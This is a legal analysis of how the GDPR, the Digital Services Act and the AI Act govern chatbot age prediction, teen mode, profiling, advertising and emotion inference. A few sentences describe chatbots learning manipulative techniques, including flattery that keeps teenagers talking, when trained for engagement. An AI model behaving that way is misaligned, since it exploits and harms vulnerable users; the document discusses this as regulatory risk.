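*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is mainly about explanations. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

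The Court held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result it produced in her case. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form she can understand. Sending her the algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The explanation is meant to enable people to "understand and challenge the automated decision" (Court press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

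OpenAI tells users on its help page that the software may look at topics, hours of use and the age of the account. This general description would not satisfy the judgment. To explain the decision adequately, OpenAI might tell the 34-year-old that her account is three weeks old, that she uses it mostly between four and ten, and that a third of her conversations are about schoolwork. It could add that the software would have classed her as an adult without the schoolwork, so that she would know what to dispute.

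A provider could produce such an explanation by running the prediction again with one signal changed. Asking a language model to suggest why the software might have estimated her age as 15 would be riskier, because the answer could be plausible without describing the principles "actually applied". CK's case shows how misleading an explanation can be when it does not match the real assessment.

Providers may reasonably object that detailed explanations would teach 15-year-olds how to pass for adults, but they can name the signals that mattered without revealing exact thresholds. If a provider considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it has to give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the user may see. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

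This right to an explanation depends on Article 22. If teen mode does not significantly affect the 34-year-old, the provider must still give her enough information to make the processing fair, but the EDPB regards explaining the logic involved as only good practice in such cases.

### Human review and complaints

If a provider relies on consent or a contract, Article 22(3) gives users the right to human intervention, to give their side and to contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide the same rights. OpenAI offers an email address for questions and objections, but does not promise that the person who answers can change the user's age category. A support agent who can only send the user back to Persona would not count as human intervention.

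A proper reviewer could often determine a user's age without a passport or a selfie. The 34-year-old might have paid for her subscription with a credit card for years, or she might use the chatbot through her employer. She could also point to conversations that make her age obvious and let the reviewer read only those. Some 15-year-olds would try the same approach, perhaps with a parent's card, so the reviewer would sometimes be wrong, as software that estimates age from faces sometimes is.

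If the provider refuses, she can complain to a data protection authority, and a court can fully review the authority's decision. She can also sue the provider and claim compensation. These remedies are slow. OQ complained in October 2018, the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the Court of Justice answered the German court's questions in December 2023. CK won her case in Austria in 2019 and was still trying to have the decision enforced when the Court ruled in February 2025. Few people would spend five years contesting a guarded answer about dieting, so most misjudged adults will in practice depend on whatever remedy the provider offers.

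### Is a selfie adequate redress?

OpenAI's main remedy is the Persona check. It can be much faster than a complaint, and passing it removes the restrictions and ends the age predictions. Many adults will prefer it to writing a letter about their rights.

But in this check, nobody reviews the prediction or looks at why the software was wrong. The user has to pass a separate test and hand over more personal data to correct the provider's mistake. If the test is an age estimate from a selfie, she is contesting one automated judgment by submitting to another, which may itself fall under Article 22. The EDPB points out that the methods people use to prove their age can also involve automated decisions.

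The check also excludes some people, because not everyone has a suitable identity document and a disability may make a live selfie difficult. In its statement, the EDPB asks for other methods for people at risk of discrimination, where reasonably possible, and for people who object to a particular method. Persona may offer a choice between a selfie and a document in some countries. For someone who objects to both, the only other options on OpenAI's help page are to stay in teen mode or write an email.

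A selfie or an identity document is therefore acceptable as one way to leave teen mode, but not as the only way. If Article 22 applies, the provider must also offer a review by someone with the power to change the result. Even if Article 22 does not apply, the EDPB expects redress for users whose age a service has got wrong, and selfie or document checks do not meet that expectation well because many people have good reason to refuse them. An age token would remove much of the problem because it reveals nothing about its holder except age.

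### When a minor is in the adult version

The 15-year-old in the adult version has the same rights, but they are of little use. The teenager gets no email, because nothing has changed. Classing the account as an adult's is arguably also an automated decision, and exposure to harmful advice is a significant effect. But the teenager wanted the adult version and is unlikely to contest the decision.

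Even a minor who wants the protections may find them difficult to get. OpenAI's settings have no age-verification button for accounts already classed as 18 or older, so a 15-year-old who regrets having lied would probably have to send an email. The right to rectification still applies, because Article 16 does not depend on who caused the error. Providers also have little reason to demand proof, since an adult who falsely claims to be 15 would only get a more restricted chatbot. A provider could therefore offer a button that switches teen mode on.

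Parents are more likely to complain than their children, but may not know the account exists. A parent who finds it and writes to the provider has to show a connection to the child, and the provider has to make sure it is not revealing a stranger's conversations.

If the 15-year-old comes to harm, the family could use the right of access to ask whether the software ever marked the user as a possible minor and how close the score came to the threshold. Scores that stayed just below the threshold for months would be strong evidence in a claim for compensation, but only if the provider had kept them. The EDPB advises against permanently storing estimated ages, which protects the child's privacy but could leave the family without that evidence.

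Minors whom the software mistakes for adults rarely complain, so an authority may have to test the system as a whole. The EDPB's statement requires age assurance to reach an adequate and consistent level of accuracy, and says services should be able to demonstrate that it works. An authority could therefore demand the share of minors that the software misses, which users could not learn by requesting their own data.

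## What does the Digital Services Act require of AI chatbots that minors use?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) protects minors through two sets of rules, and a chatbot can fall under both, one or neither. Article 28 applies to online platforms, except those run by the smallest companies. Articles 34 and 35 apply only to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large. Neither set mentions age prediction, but the Commission has set out what it expects from platforms that check ages. An age-prediction system like OpenAI's would meet only some of these expectations.

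### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

Article 3 of the DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public, such as Instagram. A private conversation with a chatbot is not disseminated to the public, so it does not fit this definition. A search engine lets people search "in principle, all websites", and ChatGPT can do that. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that both the Commission and OpenAI, in its transparency reports, have treated ChatGPT as a search engine since 2024.

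The designation of 31 August 2026 followed the same approach. In its announcement, the European Commission calls ChatGPT "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine", because it answers users' queries partly by searching the web. The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms on the same day because their users spread content to the public.

The user numbers behind the designation also concern search. ChatGPT had 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU on the Commission's list that day, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer figure of about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. That figure covers only what OpenAI calls "our online search features", so it excludes people who chat without ever triggering a search.

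ChatGPT might also be a platform, because its users can publish customised versions of the chatbot for others. This looks like dissemination to the public, though the DSA disregards features that are minor and purely ancillary to another service. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam quoted in The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, sees ChatGPT as a mixture of search engine, platform and publisher of its own content. The article argues that the platform label would have helped OpenAI, because platforms are generally not liable for what their users upload, and the label might imply that the model's answers are someone else's content. That risk seems overstated, since a company can host its users' creations and still be responsible for the text its own model writes.

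So far, the Commission has classed ChatGPT only as a search engine. Articles 34 and 35 therefore apply to it, but Article 28 does not, unless the Commission or a court decides that part of the service is also a platform. Article 28 is addressed to platforms, so designation as a search engine cannot bring a service under it, although PPC Land lists the article among the rules that "attach on designation".

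### The conversations in between

Suppose the 15-year-old asks ChatGPT how to lose five kilos. The exchange clearly belongs to the designated service if ChatGPT searches the web and summarises what it finds, but this is disputed if the model answers from its training alone. A single conversation can contain both kinds of answer, and the teenager may not notice the difference.

Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", since Article 34 covers risks from a service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". The Next Web summarises reporting by Politico journalists who thought the designation was too narrow to cover most conversations. Christel Schaldemose, one of the European Parliament's main negotiators on the DSA, complained that emotional dependency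 and manipulative design fall outside its strongest obligations. All of them commented without the full text of the decision, which the Commission had not yet published in early September.

The wording of Article 34 favours the broader view, at least for age prediction. The same model writes answers with and without a search, and teen mode changes both. OpenAI could not assess how its search function treats minors without examining how it decides who is a minor. The broader view is harder to apply to a teenager who spends every evening talking to ChatGPT about loneliness and never triggers a search. The resulting dependence may well be the more serious risk, but it is hard to call it a risk of a search engine.

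### What OpenAI has to do by January 2027

Under Article 33(6) of the DSA (Council of the EU, 2022), the extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider. The Commission says the deadline is January 2027, while PPC Land says it is the end of December 2026. Until then, OpenAI has only the general obligations of a search engine.

Article 34 requires a risk assessment by that date, at least once a year afterwards, and before the provider introduces any function "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. If OpenAI launched or substantially changed age prediction in the EU after the deadline, it would probably have to assess the effects first. The risks it must consider include harm to minors, users' mental well-being, private life, data protection and freedom of expression. Age prediction may reduce some of these risks for the 15-year-old, but it creates others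 for the 34-year-old whose conversations the software analyses.

Under Article 35, the provider must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found, with particular attention to fundamental rights. The listed examples include "age verification and parental control tools", "as appropriate". Age estimation is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive, so OpenAI could offer age prediction as its measure. The Commission could object that the system misses too many minors, or that it profiles too many adults for what it achieves.

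The Commission would need figures that OpenAI has not published to make either argument. The designation lets the Commission investigate, and OpenAI must keep the documents supporting its risk assessments for at least three years and hand them over on request. Independent auditors must examine OpenAI's compliance every year. Under Article 40, approved researchers can ask for data to study risks to minors and judge whether the company's measures work. A researcher could request the share of minors whom age prediction misses. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

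### Where smaller chatbots stand

Whether the DSA covers other chatbots depends largely on features that have little to do with the danger to a child. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters who asked about ChatGPT in 2025 that language models could come under the DSA, but only after a "case-by-case" analysis, GDN Online reported.

The homework app from the earlier example answers pupils privately and does not search the web. It is probably neither a platform nor a search engine, so Articles 28, 34 and 35 would not apply, even if every user were a child. The GDPR and the AI Act would still apply. If the app added web search, it might become a search engine, but with fewer than 45 million users it would have only general duties, such as writing its terms so that minors can understand them.

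A companion app is much closer to a platform if users publish invented characters on it for others to talk to, as they do on Character.AI. If it counts as one, Article 28 would apply regardless of the number of users, unless the provider is a micro or small enterprise. Article 19, reproduced in EdLaw's *Online-platform gate and protection of minors*, exempts these firms, which have fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A companion app run by a dozen people can therefore be exempt even if it is popular with teenagers.

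The DSA applies most clearly to chatbots inside social networks. In October 2025 the Commission signalled that the DSA might cover a large AI model built into a service it had already designated, according to Agence Europe. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) add detailed advice for platforms that minors can use. A chatbot should not turn on automatically or appear among a minor's suggested contacts. It should be easy to turn off and should not steer minors towards purchases. The platform should assess the risks before offering the chatbot, and should warn minors throughout each conversation, in language they understand, that it is not a person and can be wrong.

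The DSA protects a 15-year-old better when a chatbot sits inside Instagram than when the same model runs in its own app. The difference exists because the legislature wrote the DSA in 2022 for companies that distribute other people's content, before most people had used a chatbot, and not because the teenager is more vulnerable on Instagram.

### Advertising to users who are probably minors

Article 28(2) forbids platforms to show advertisements based on profiling when they are "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. The DSA sets no percentage for reasonable certainty. In the earlier example of a service with a million accounts, 67% of the accounts flagged at the looser threshold belonged to minors, and 87% at the stricter one. Few people would call 67% reasonable certainty, though many would accept 87%. These figures are averages, so a provider that scores each account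 separately could be nearly sure about some users and doubtful about others.

A provider that earns money from advertising has a reason to demand more certainty that a user is a minor before turning off profiled advertisements than before restricting answers. That would be difficult to defend, because a regulator could fairly ask why a score that is good enough to withhold information from someone is not good enough to stop profiling them for advertisers. OpenAI avoids the problem by showing no advertisements in teenagers' accounts. Because it treats users as teenagers by default when their age is uncertain, many adults should see no advertisements either.

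The ban still allows advertisements that do not depend on a profile. ChatGPT began showing advertisements to users of its free and cheapest paid versions in Europe in August 2026, and PPC Land reports that OpenAI at first selected them by conversation topic, general location and type of device. Software that shows an advertisement only because the current question is about running shoes is not evaluating the person who asked. If it also keeps a record that the user asked about weight loss last week and school exams the week before, it is building a profile.

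Article 26(3) prohibits platforms from showing anyone, adult or minor, advertisements based on profiling with special category data. According to PPC Land, the EDPB has confirmed that this ban applies even where the GDPR would allow the processing, so a user's explicit consent does not lift it. Even if the 34-year-old agreed to personalised advertising, a platform could not lawfully show them an advertisement for wigs based on an earlier conversation about chemotherapy. Because the Court of Justice interprets health data broadly, an advertiser-funded chatbot would have to exclude much of what its users write from its ad targeting.

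Like Article 28, Article 26 applies to platforms, so it is uncertain whether it covers ChatGPT. OpenAI will at least have to include its advertising system in the risk assessment and publish a searchable record of the advertisements it shows, because those duties also apply to very large search engines.

### What Article 28(3) leaves open

Under Article 28(3), the duty to protect minors does not oblige platforms to process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. The provision has to reconcile child protection with data minimisation, and it can be read in two main ways.

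On the first reading, it shields platforms that do not know their users' ages. An authority could not penalise such a platform for failing to find out, and could only demand measures that work without that knowledge, such as safer settings for everybody. Recital 71 supports this reading, since it refers to data minimisation and states that the advertising ban should not lead platforms to gather more data than they already have to identify minors.

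The European Commission reads Article 28(3) mainly as a limit on how much data an age check may use. In its guidelines, it cites the paragraph when explaining that a provider should process only the age-related data it strictly needs. It also describes age checks as appropriate and proportionate for a range of services, and it rejects self-declaration as neither robust nor accurate enough. A platform that offers gambling and asks only for a date of birth would therefore fall short of what the Commission expects, even though no article of the Act requires it to collect more.

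The two readings differ less than they seem to. Under Article 28(3), protecting minors "shall not oblige" a platform to process additional personal data to check ages, but the platform may still do so if the GDPR permits it. An authority can penalise the platform for exposing minors to harm, and the platform can respond either by removing the danger for everyone or by finding out who is a minor. Turning off autoplaying videos for everyone takes little away from adults. A gambling site would have to close down to remove the danger for everyone, so in practice it has to check ages even though Article 28(3) does not require it to. A general chatbot is in between, because caution with everyone would restrict adults only slightly on dieting but much more on sexual role play.

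In the draft guidelines, the Commission wanted platforms to consider how many of their users were minors. The EDPB (2025) pointed out that the draft did not make clear whether platforms had to find out that number. The final version still refers to the "number and type of users". It also lists signs from which a provider can be expected to know that minors use its service, including audience research, promotion aimed at minors and the service's known appeal to them. A provider can use a survey to find out what share of a chatbot's users are under 18 without identifying any of them.

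### When the Commission expects more than an estimate

Following the guidelines does not guarantee compliance, but the Commission has committed to applying them when it enforces Article 28. The guidelines expressly do not interpret the extra duties of very large services, so they are not a formal test for ChatGPT. However, the Commission allows those services to combine its recommended risk review with the assessment under Article 34, and it is unlikely to then judge a chatbot's age checks by completely different standards.

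A platform should start by reviewing its risks, and repeat the review at least once a year and after significant changes, which include adding generative AI tools or altering its age checks. It should restrict access by age only if milder measures would not protect minors well enough, and publish its reasoning either way. If only some features are dangerous, it should restrict only those. This is a reason not to sort every chatbot user into one of two versions when only a few functions raise concern.

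The European Commission expects age verification for alcohol, tobacco, drugs, gambling and pornography, and wherever the law sets a minimum age. It also expects it for other risks that nothing less intrusive would reduce as effectively, and for services whose own terms require users to be 18 because of risks to minors. Estimation is acceptable in two situations:

- the platform's terms set a minimum age below 18 because of the risks it has identified;
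- the risks are medium, meaning too high for self-declaration or no check at all but not high enough to justify verification.

A platform can also temporarily use age estimation instead of verification if no suitable verification method is available yet and the platform proves that estimation performs comparably.

Applied to chatbots, these rules would require age verification from a provider that bans minors because its service is risky for them, while a provider that admits teenagers to a restricted version could argue that its risks are medium and that age estimation is enough. Anthropic, which admits only adults to Claude and looks for signs of minors in conversations, would not meet the verification requirement if Claude were a platform. Its ban would not exempt it from Article 28, because the Commission does not accept that a platform is closed to minors just because its terms exclude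 them. The distinction makes some sense, since a company that bans minors has judged the danger serious enough to keep them out, but it also rewards companies for judging their own risks to be moderate.

If a chatbot admits teenagers but its adult version produces pornographic stories or pictures, the Commission's list calls for age verification before anyone can reach that material, and an estimate that the user is probably over 18 would not be enough.

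ChatGPT also has a minimum age of 13, which its age prediction does not enforce. OpenAI says the software predicts whether a user is under 18, so a ten-year-old it classified correctly would be put in teen mode, even though ChatGPT's terms do not allow ten-year-olds to use it.

### The error of two years either way

The guidelines give an example of poor age estimation using an invented social network called SadMedia. SadMedia considers its risks medium, so it sets a minimum age of 13. It enforces this with its own age-estimation model, which it claims is accurate to within two years. The European Commission considers this inadequate because the model lets in many children under 13 and keeps out many who are old enough.

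Suppose the same margin applies at 18, with the error equally likely to be anywhere between two years too low and two years too high. The system then treats a user of exact age *a*, between 16 and 18, as an adult with probability (*a* − 16)/4, which is 25% on the 17th birthday and almost 50% just before the 18th. If users' ages are spread evenly, a quarter of 16- and 17-year-olds get the adult version, and a quarter of 18- and 19-year-olds get the version for minors.

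The provider could add a safety margin by requiring an estimated age of at least 20 for the adult version. No minor would then pass, but half of all adults between 18 and 22 would be put in teen mode, including everyone who has just turned 18. This is the same trade-off between missing minors and misjudging adults, concentrated in the years around the limit. A provider could hide this trade-off completely by reporting only its accuracy across all ages, since hardly any system confuses a 12-year-old with a 45-year-old.

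OpenAI has not said that its software has a two-year margin. The comparison with SadMedia is also inexact, because SadMedia shuts out the people it misjudges, whereas an adult in teen mode can still use the chatbot. A regulator could therefore tolerate more errors among adults than it would at SadMedia, but there is no similar reason to tolerate treating minors as adults.

### How age prediction scores on the five criteria

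A platform should examine five features of any age-checking method before adopting it. In the Commission's view, a method that fails on them cannot count as appropriate and proportionate. OpenAI's published description of its method allows at least a provisional assessment.

| Criterion | What the Commission looks for | Age prediction from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct results, measured by clear public metrics | OpenAI has published no error rates |
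| Reliability | Works at any time and in real conditions | Weak for new or rarely used accounts |
| Robustness | Minors cannot easily get round it | Exposed to borrowed accounts and adult-sounding use |
| Non-intrusiveness | No equally effective method intrudes less | Analyses every unverified user |
| Non-discrimination | Suits all minors, whatever their disability, language or background | No published results by group |

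The first criterion would be the easiest to meet, because OpenAI could measure its errors and publish them. The European Commission wants platforms to give false positive and false negative rates for the methods they consider.

Reliability is a deeper problem, because age prediction needs a history of use. The Commission recommends checking age when the user opens an account, where possible. It accepts age estimation, provided this happens before access when a later check would fail to protect minors. But a new account has no record of active hours or topics for the software to use. If a 15-year-old signs up with a false date of birth and asks about extreme diets five minutes later, the software has only that date and one conversation from which to estimate age.

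A provider can deal with this gap in two ways. It can give new users the adult version until the software has enough data to estimate their age, but then a minor who is moved to teen mode can open a new account. Or it can put new users in teen mode until the estimate is reliable, so that minors gain nothing from a new account, but every new adult starts with restrictions. OpenAI takes the second approach by defaulting to the safer version in uncertain cases, which matches the Commission's advice that unregistered visitors should get the most protective settings. Although the system is meant to spare people identity checks, new adult users who do not want to wait must complete one through Persona.

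The Commission also requires either that an independent third party provide the age estimate or that the system be independently audited, notably for security and data protection. OpenAI runs its own age prediction, so it would need the audit. The annual DSA audit could examine the system, but it would mainly assess whether OpenAI complies with the DSA. An auditor could find that age prediction reduces risks to minors without showing that the software uses as little data as it could.

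The Commission also wants platforms to offer more than one method of checking age and a way to complain about mistakes, both of which are easier to arrange. In a second example, SadMedia tells rejected users to "try again" with the same test, which the Commission considers neither appropriate nor proportionate. OpenAI does better, at least for accounts with the Persona option, because Persona uses different evidence from the age prediction.

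Non-intrusiveness is the hardest criterion for age prediction to meet. The EDPB warned the Commission not to assume that a rough guess from behaviour invades privacy less than a passport check, because estimation can involve profiling users on a large scale to work out which of them are likely to be minors. The final guidelines similarly state that less accurate methods may process more personal data than accurate ones. A passport check reveals a great deal about a person but happens once, whereas age prediction, as OpenAI describes it, continues for as long as the account remains unverified.

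The Commission adds that data processed to establish a user's age can "in no circumstances" be stored or used for other purposes. This makes more sense if it covers only the data that the age check adds, such as a selfie, a probability score or a list of topics compiled for the prediction. If it also covered the conversations and activity logs that the provider already stores to run the chatbot, predicting age from behaviour would be impossible. On the narrower reading, OpenAI could keep the 34-year-old's conversations in her chat history, but it could not reuse the label "talks about school in the evenings" to recommend a subscription for teachers.

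## Which kinds of profiling does the AI Act prohibit?

The GDPR and the DSA mostly set conditions for profiling, but Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits some practices outright, even when a provider has a legal basis for them under the GDPR. Each ban concerns a particular use of a profile or a particular kind of data. None covers profiling in general, or guessing users' ages to protect those who seem young.

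Five of the AI Act's bans could apply to a chatbot that adapts to its user. The most detailed official interpretation is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), which does not bind courts. The bans apply to both the provider of an AI system and its deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a school that makes its pupils use a homework app. A company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are so high.

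### Manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) applies when an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour. This means that the techniques appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

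The ban on manipulative AI can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation or the harm. The European Commission notes that a model can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from human feedback that happens to reward them. One of its examples is a well-being chatbot that leads some users to exercise excessively, without rest or water, although its provider only wanted to make them healthier. The ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

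The ban covers a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, if suicidal behaviour or similar harm is a likely result. An app that behaves like a human to be more appealing is outside the ban if serious harm and unhealthy attachment are unlikely. The two apps could have almost the same design, and dependence may take months to develop, so a provider can't be sure at launch whether the ban covers its app.

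### Exploiting age, disability or poverty

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An authority does not have to prove that the system used a covert technique or impaired the person's decision, because the Commission considers people in these groups less able to protect themselves.

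The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Heavy debt or temporary unemployment may qualify as an economic situation, but loneliness does not qualify because anyone can be lonely. A provider that exploits an adult's loneliness can therefore violate only the ban on manipulation. Everyone under 18 counts as a child, and harm that would be tolerable for an adult may be significant for a child.

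The ban covers a game that analyses how a child plays and then times unpredictable rewards to produce compulsive use. It also covers a chatbot that simulates feelings to foster unhealthy attachment in children and keep them talking, if this is likely to harm them significantly. It does not affect AI that helps children learn. A bank may use a customer's age in a system designed to protect vulnerable customers, if the system complies with other EU law.

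### When one profile both protects and exploits

Both bans depend on what happens after a trait is inferred, not on the inference itself, so the law treats protection and exploitation differently. If a provider uses the label "probably under 18" only to switch on teen mode, it is not using a 15-year-old's immaturity to push them into a harmful decision. If the provider also uses the label to choose notifications that will bring the teenager back at midnight, and the teenager loses sleep and becomes dependent on the app, it may be breaking the law.

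These bans therefore mostly don't cover steering someone for their own good, even covertly. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, causing some discomfort but no significant harm. This is surprisingly permissive for a law that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, aims to preserve people's ability to make autonomous decisions.

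An authority can judge each use of a profile separately by its effects, so the provider could keep teen mode but would have to stop the midnight notifications. Having labelled the account as a child's could even weaken the provider's defence. The Commission asks whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and the provider would struggle to argue that it did not expect a child to be using the account.

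A provider could also exploit teenagers by accident. For example, it might let the chatbot see the age label so that its answers suit the user, and separately train the chatbot to make conversations longer. The chatbot may then learn which flattery works best on teenagers. Since the effect is enough for the ban to apply, even without intent, the provider has good reason to keep the label away from any system that optimises for engagement or sales, and to test how the chatbot treats teenagers.

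If the software has mistaken the 15-year-old for an adult, the provider cannot be targeting the teenager's age. But when a design exploits users regardless of their vulnerabilities, the Commission would apply the manipulation ban and consider the design's particular effects on children.

Many practices that people would call exploitative, such as using a teenager's insecurity to sell them an overpriced subscription, cause too little harm to fall under either ban. The DSA's ban on advertising to minors based on profiling has no harm threshold, and EU consumer law on unfair commercial practices does not require significant harm either.

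### Is teen mode a form of social scoring?

Article 5(1)(c) prohibits social scoring by private companies as well as governments. It covers AI that evaluates or classifies people over a certain period, based on their social behaviour or on "known, inferred or predicted" personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the resulting score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment that occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour.

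The European Commission accepts that a score can be a simple label and that treatment can be unfavourable without causing harm. Age prediction therefore meets parts of this definition. The software classifies the 34-year-old from her behaviour over time, and if it mistakes her for a minor, she receives a worse service than other adults. Teen mode still falls outside the ban if the data come from her use of the same chatbot and the restrictions are a reasonable way to protect minors. The ban would be more likely to apply if the provider used the label "probably under 18" to refuse her a discount in an unrelated shop.

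An insurer may not base life insurance premiums on spending data from a customer's bank that are unrelated to eligibility for the insurance. However, it may charge a driver more if a device in the car has recorded speeding, as long as the increase is proportionate to the risk.

Even with a human reviewer, the ban applies if the AI's output plays a sufficiently important role in the final score. Buying the score from another firm does not exempt a company from the ban.

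### Profiles of misuse risk

AI providers also look for users who may be misusing a model, for example to commit fraud or break into computers, and restrict or close their accounts. According to the European Commission, the social scoring ban does not cover profiling users for safety reasons if the data are relevant to that purpose and the treatment is not disproportionate to how serious the user's misbehaviour is.

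This test works well for someone who has repeatedly asked for help stealing passwords, but less well for predictions, because a risk profile can flag people who have done nothing wrong, such as a computer security student whose questions resemble an attacker's. The provider then has no misbehaviour to measure the restriction against and has to justify it by the danger alone. Withholding only the most dangerous answers until the student explains their purpose would probably pass, but closing the student's account because of a prediction would be much harder to defend.

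A misuse profile comes closer to social scoring when its data or its consequences have little to do with misuse. Attempts to bypass the model's safeguards are relevant data, but a user's debts or family situation are usually irrelevant. Similarly, restricting the capability the user seems to be abusing is related to the misuse, while passing the score to an employer or landlord is unrelated. If an authority investigates, the provider has to show that it lawfully collected relevant data and that the treatment is justified.

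Article 5(1)(d) separately prohibits AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban is aimed mainly at law enforcement and normally doesn't cover a company that assesses customer risk to protect its own business. But it can apply if the company makes such predictions for the police at their request, or to comply with a legal duty.

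A recent addition to Article 5 gives providers a reason to monitor for misuse. Since 2 December 2026, the addition has prohibited AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material because their providers lack reasonable safeguards. The change was made by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Its recitals list abuse detection among the possible safeguards and state that the tracking and reporting of misuse must comply with data protection law. A provider can do much of this monitoring by checking each request and image, without keeping a risk score for every user.

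### Reading emotion from words, voice and typing

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, unless the purpose is medical or related to safety. The ban does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission reads it as covering only inferences from such data. It does so because Article 3(39) defines emotion recognition systems by their use of biometric data, and the Commission wants the Act's rules on emotions to have a similar scope.

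The AI Act's definition of biometric data covers data about a person's face, voice, gestures and way of typing. Unlike the GDPR's definition, it does not require that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. Typing rhythm can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act even if it is too imprecise to be biometric data under the GDPR.

The Commission's guidelines say the ban on inferring emotions covers keystrokes but not written text. They exclude all systems that infer emotions without biometric data, and this general exclusion applies to the words of a chat message. Their example of text is software that analyses the tone of an article, which is quite different from a chatbot that infers its user's mood.

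If a school requires pupils to use a homework app, Article 5(1)(f) prohibits the app from using a pupil's voice or typing rhythm to infer that they are frustrated. The app is allowed to infer this from the message "I hate this, I give up" and offer an easier exercise. The ban does not apply when a pupil chooses to use the app at home, as the Commission explains with the example of a language app. The ban also prevents a call centre from using voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but not its customers'.

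The words "I can't go on" reveal far more than a pause between two keystrokes, so this line is hard to justify by how much a method reveals. Reliability is a better argument for it. The recital behind the ban cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Words can mislead too, but the user chose them. A court could still reject the Commission's limit, because the ban itself does not include it. A good test case would be an employer that had a chatbot search staff messages for resentment.

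The exceptions are narrow. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft, and medical use requires a certified medical device. The Commission says that AI intended to detect burnout or depression at work or in education is still banned. A school's chatbot therefore could not look for signs of depression in how pupils' voices sound, though it could look for them in what pupils write if the GDPR's rules on health data allow it.

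Voice chatbots complicate this, because a general-purpose model that processes speech may be able to infer emotion from tone. The European Commission recognises that providers may not know where their customers use this ability. It suggests that providers forbid the prohibited uses in their terms, and expects them to act if they learn that a customer is ignoring those terms. Employers and schools must obey the ban whatever the terms say.

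### Sensitive traits from a face or voice

Article 5(1)(g) prohibits AI that categorises individuals based on their biometric data to infer their race, sexual orientation, sex life, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The list resembles the one in Article 9 GDPR but leaves out health, and it does not include age either.

A chatbot that inferred from a user's voice that he was gay, and adapted its answers, would break the AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation. The ban doesn't cover software that estimates a user's age from a selfie, or software that infers sexual orientation from the words of a message, however accurately. A user whose orientation is inferred from text has to rely on Article 9 GDPR instead.

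Estimating age from a face may still be a high-risk use, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes biometric categorisation by protected characteristics. EU law protects people from age discrimination in some areas of life.

The 2026 amendments also make it easier to find out whether age checks treat some groups worse than others. They allow providers of AI systems in general, not only high-risk ones, to process special category data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with strict safeguards. A provider could use this exception to test whether its age prediction is wrong more often for adults with learning disabilities than for other adults.

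### What Article 50 obliges companies to disclose

Article 50 requires companies to disclose some uses of AI but does not prohibit any profiling. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context, according to Glenbrook's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. They must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to deepfakes, emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, as CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* explains. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* also describes a disclosure duty for AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

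These duties don't cover most of the profiling a chatbot provider might do. Article 50 entitles the 34-year-old to know that she is talking to AI, but not that software has guessed her age from her conversations. If the software used her face or voice to put her in an age group, the duty on biometric categorisation could apply. If it guessed from text, she depends on the information the GDPR requires the provider to give her.

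Telling people that a chatbot is AI does not excuse manipulating them. The Commission notes in its guidelines on the bans that the chatbot can still distort their behaviour after they learn this.

### The dates after the 2026 changes

The 2026 amendments postponed parts of the AI Act but left the original bans in force.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
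| 2 August 2026 | The transparency duties in Article 50 |
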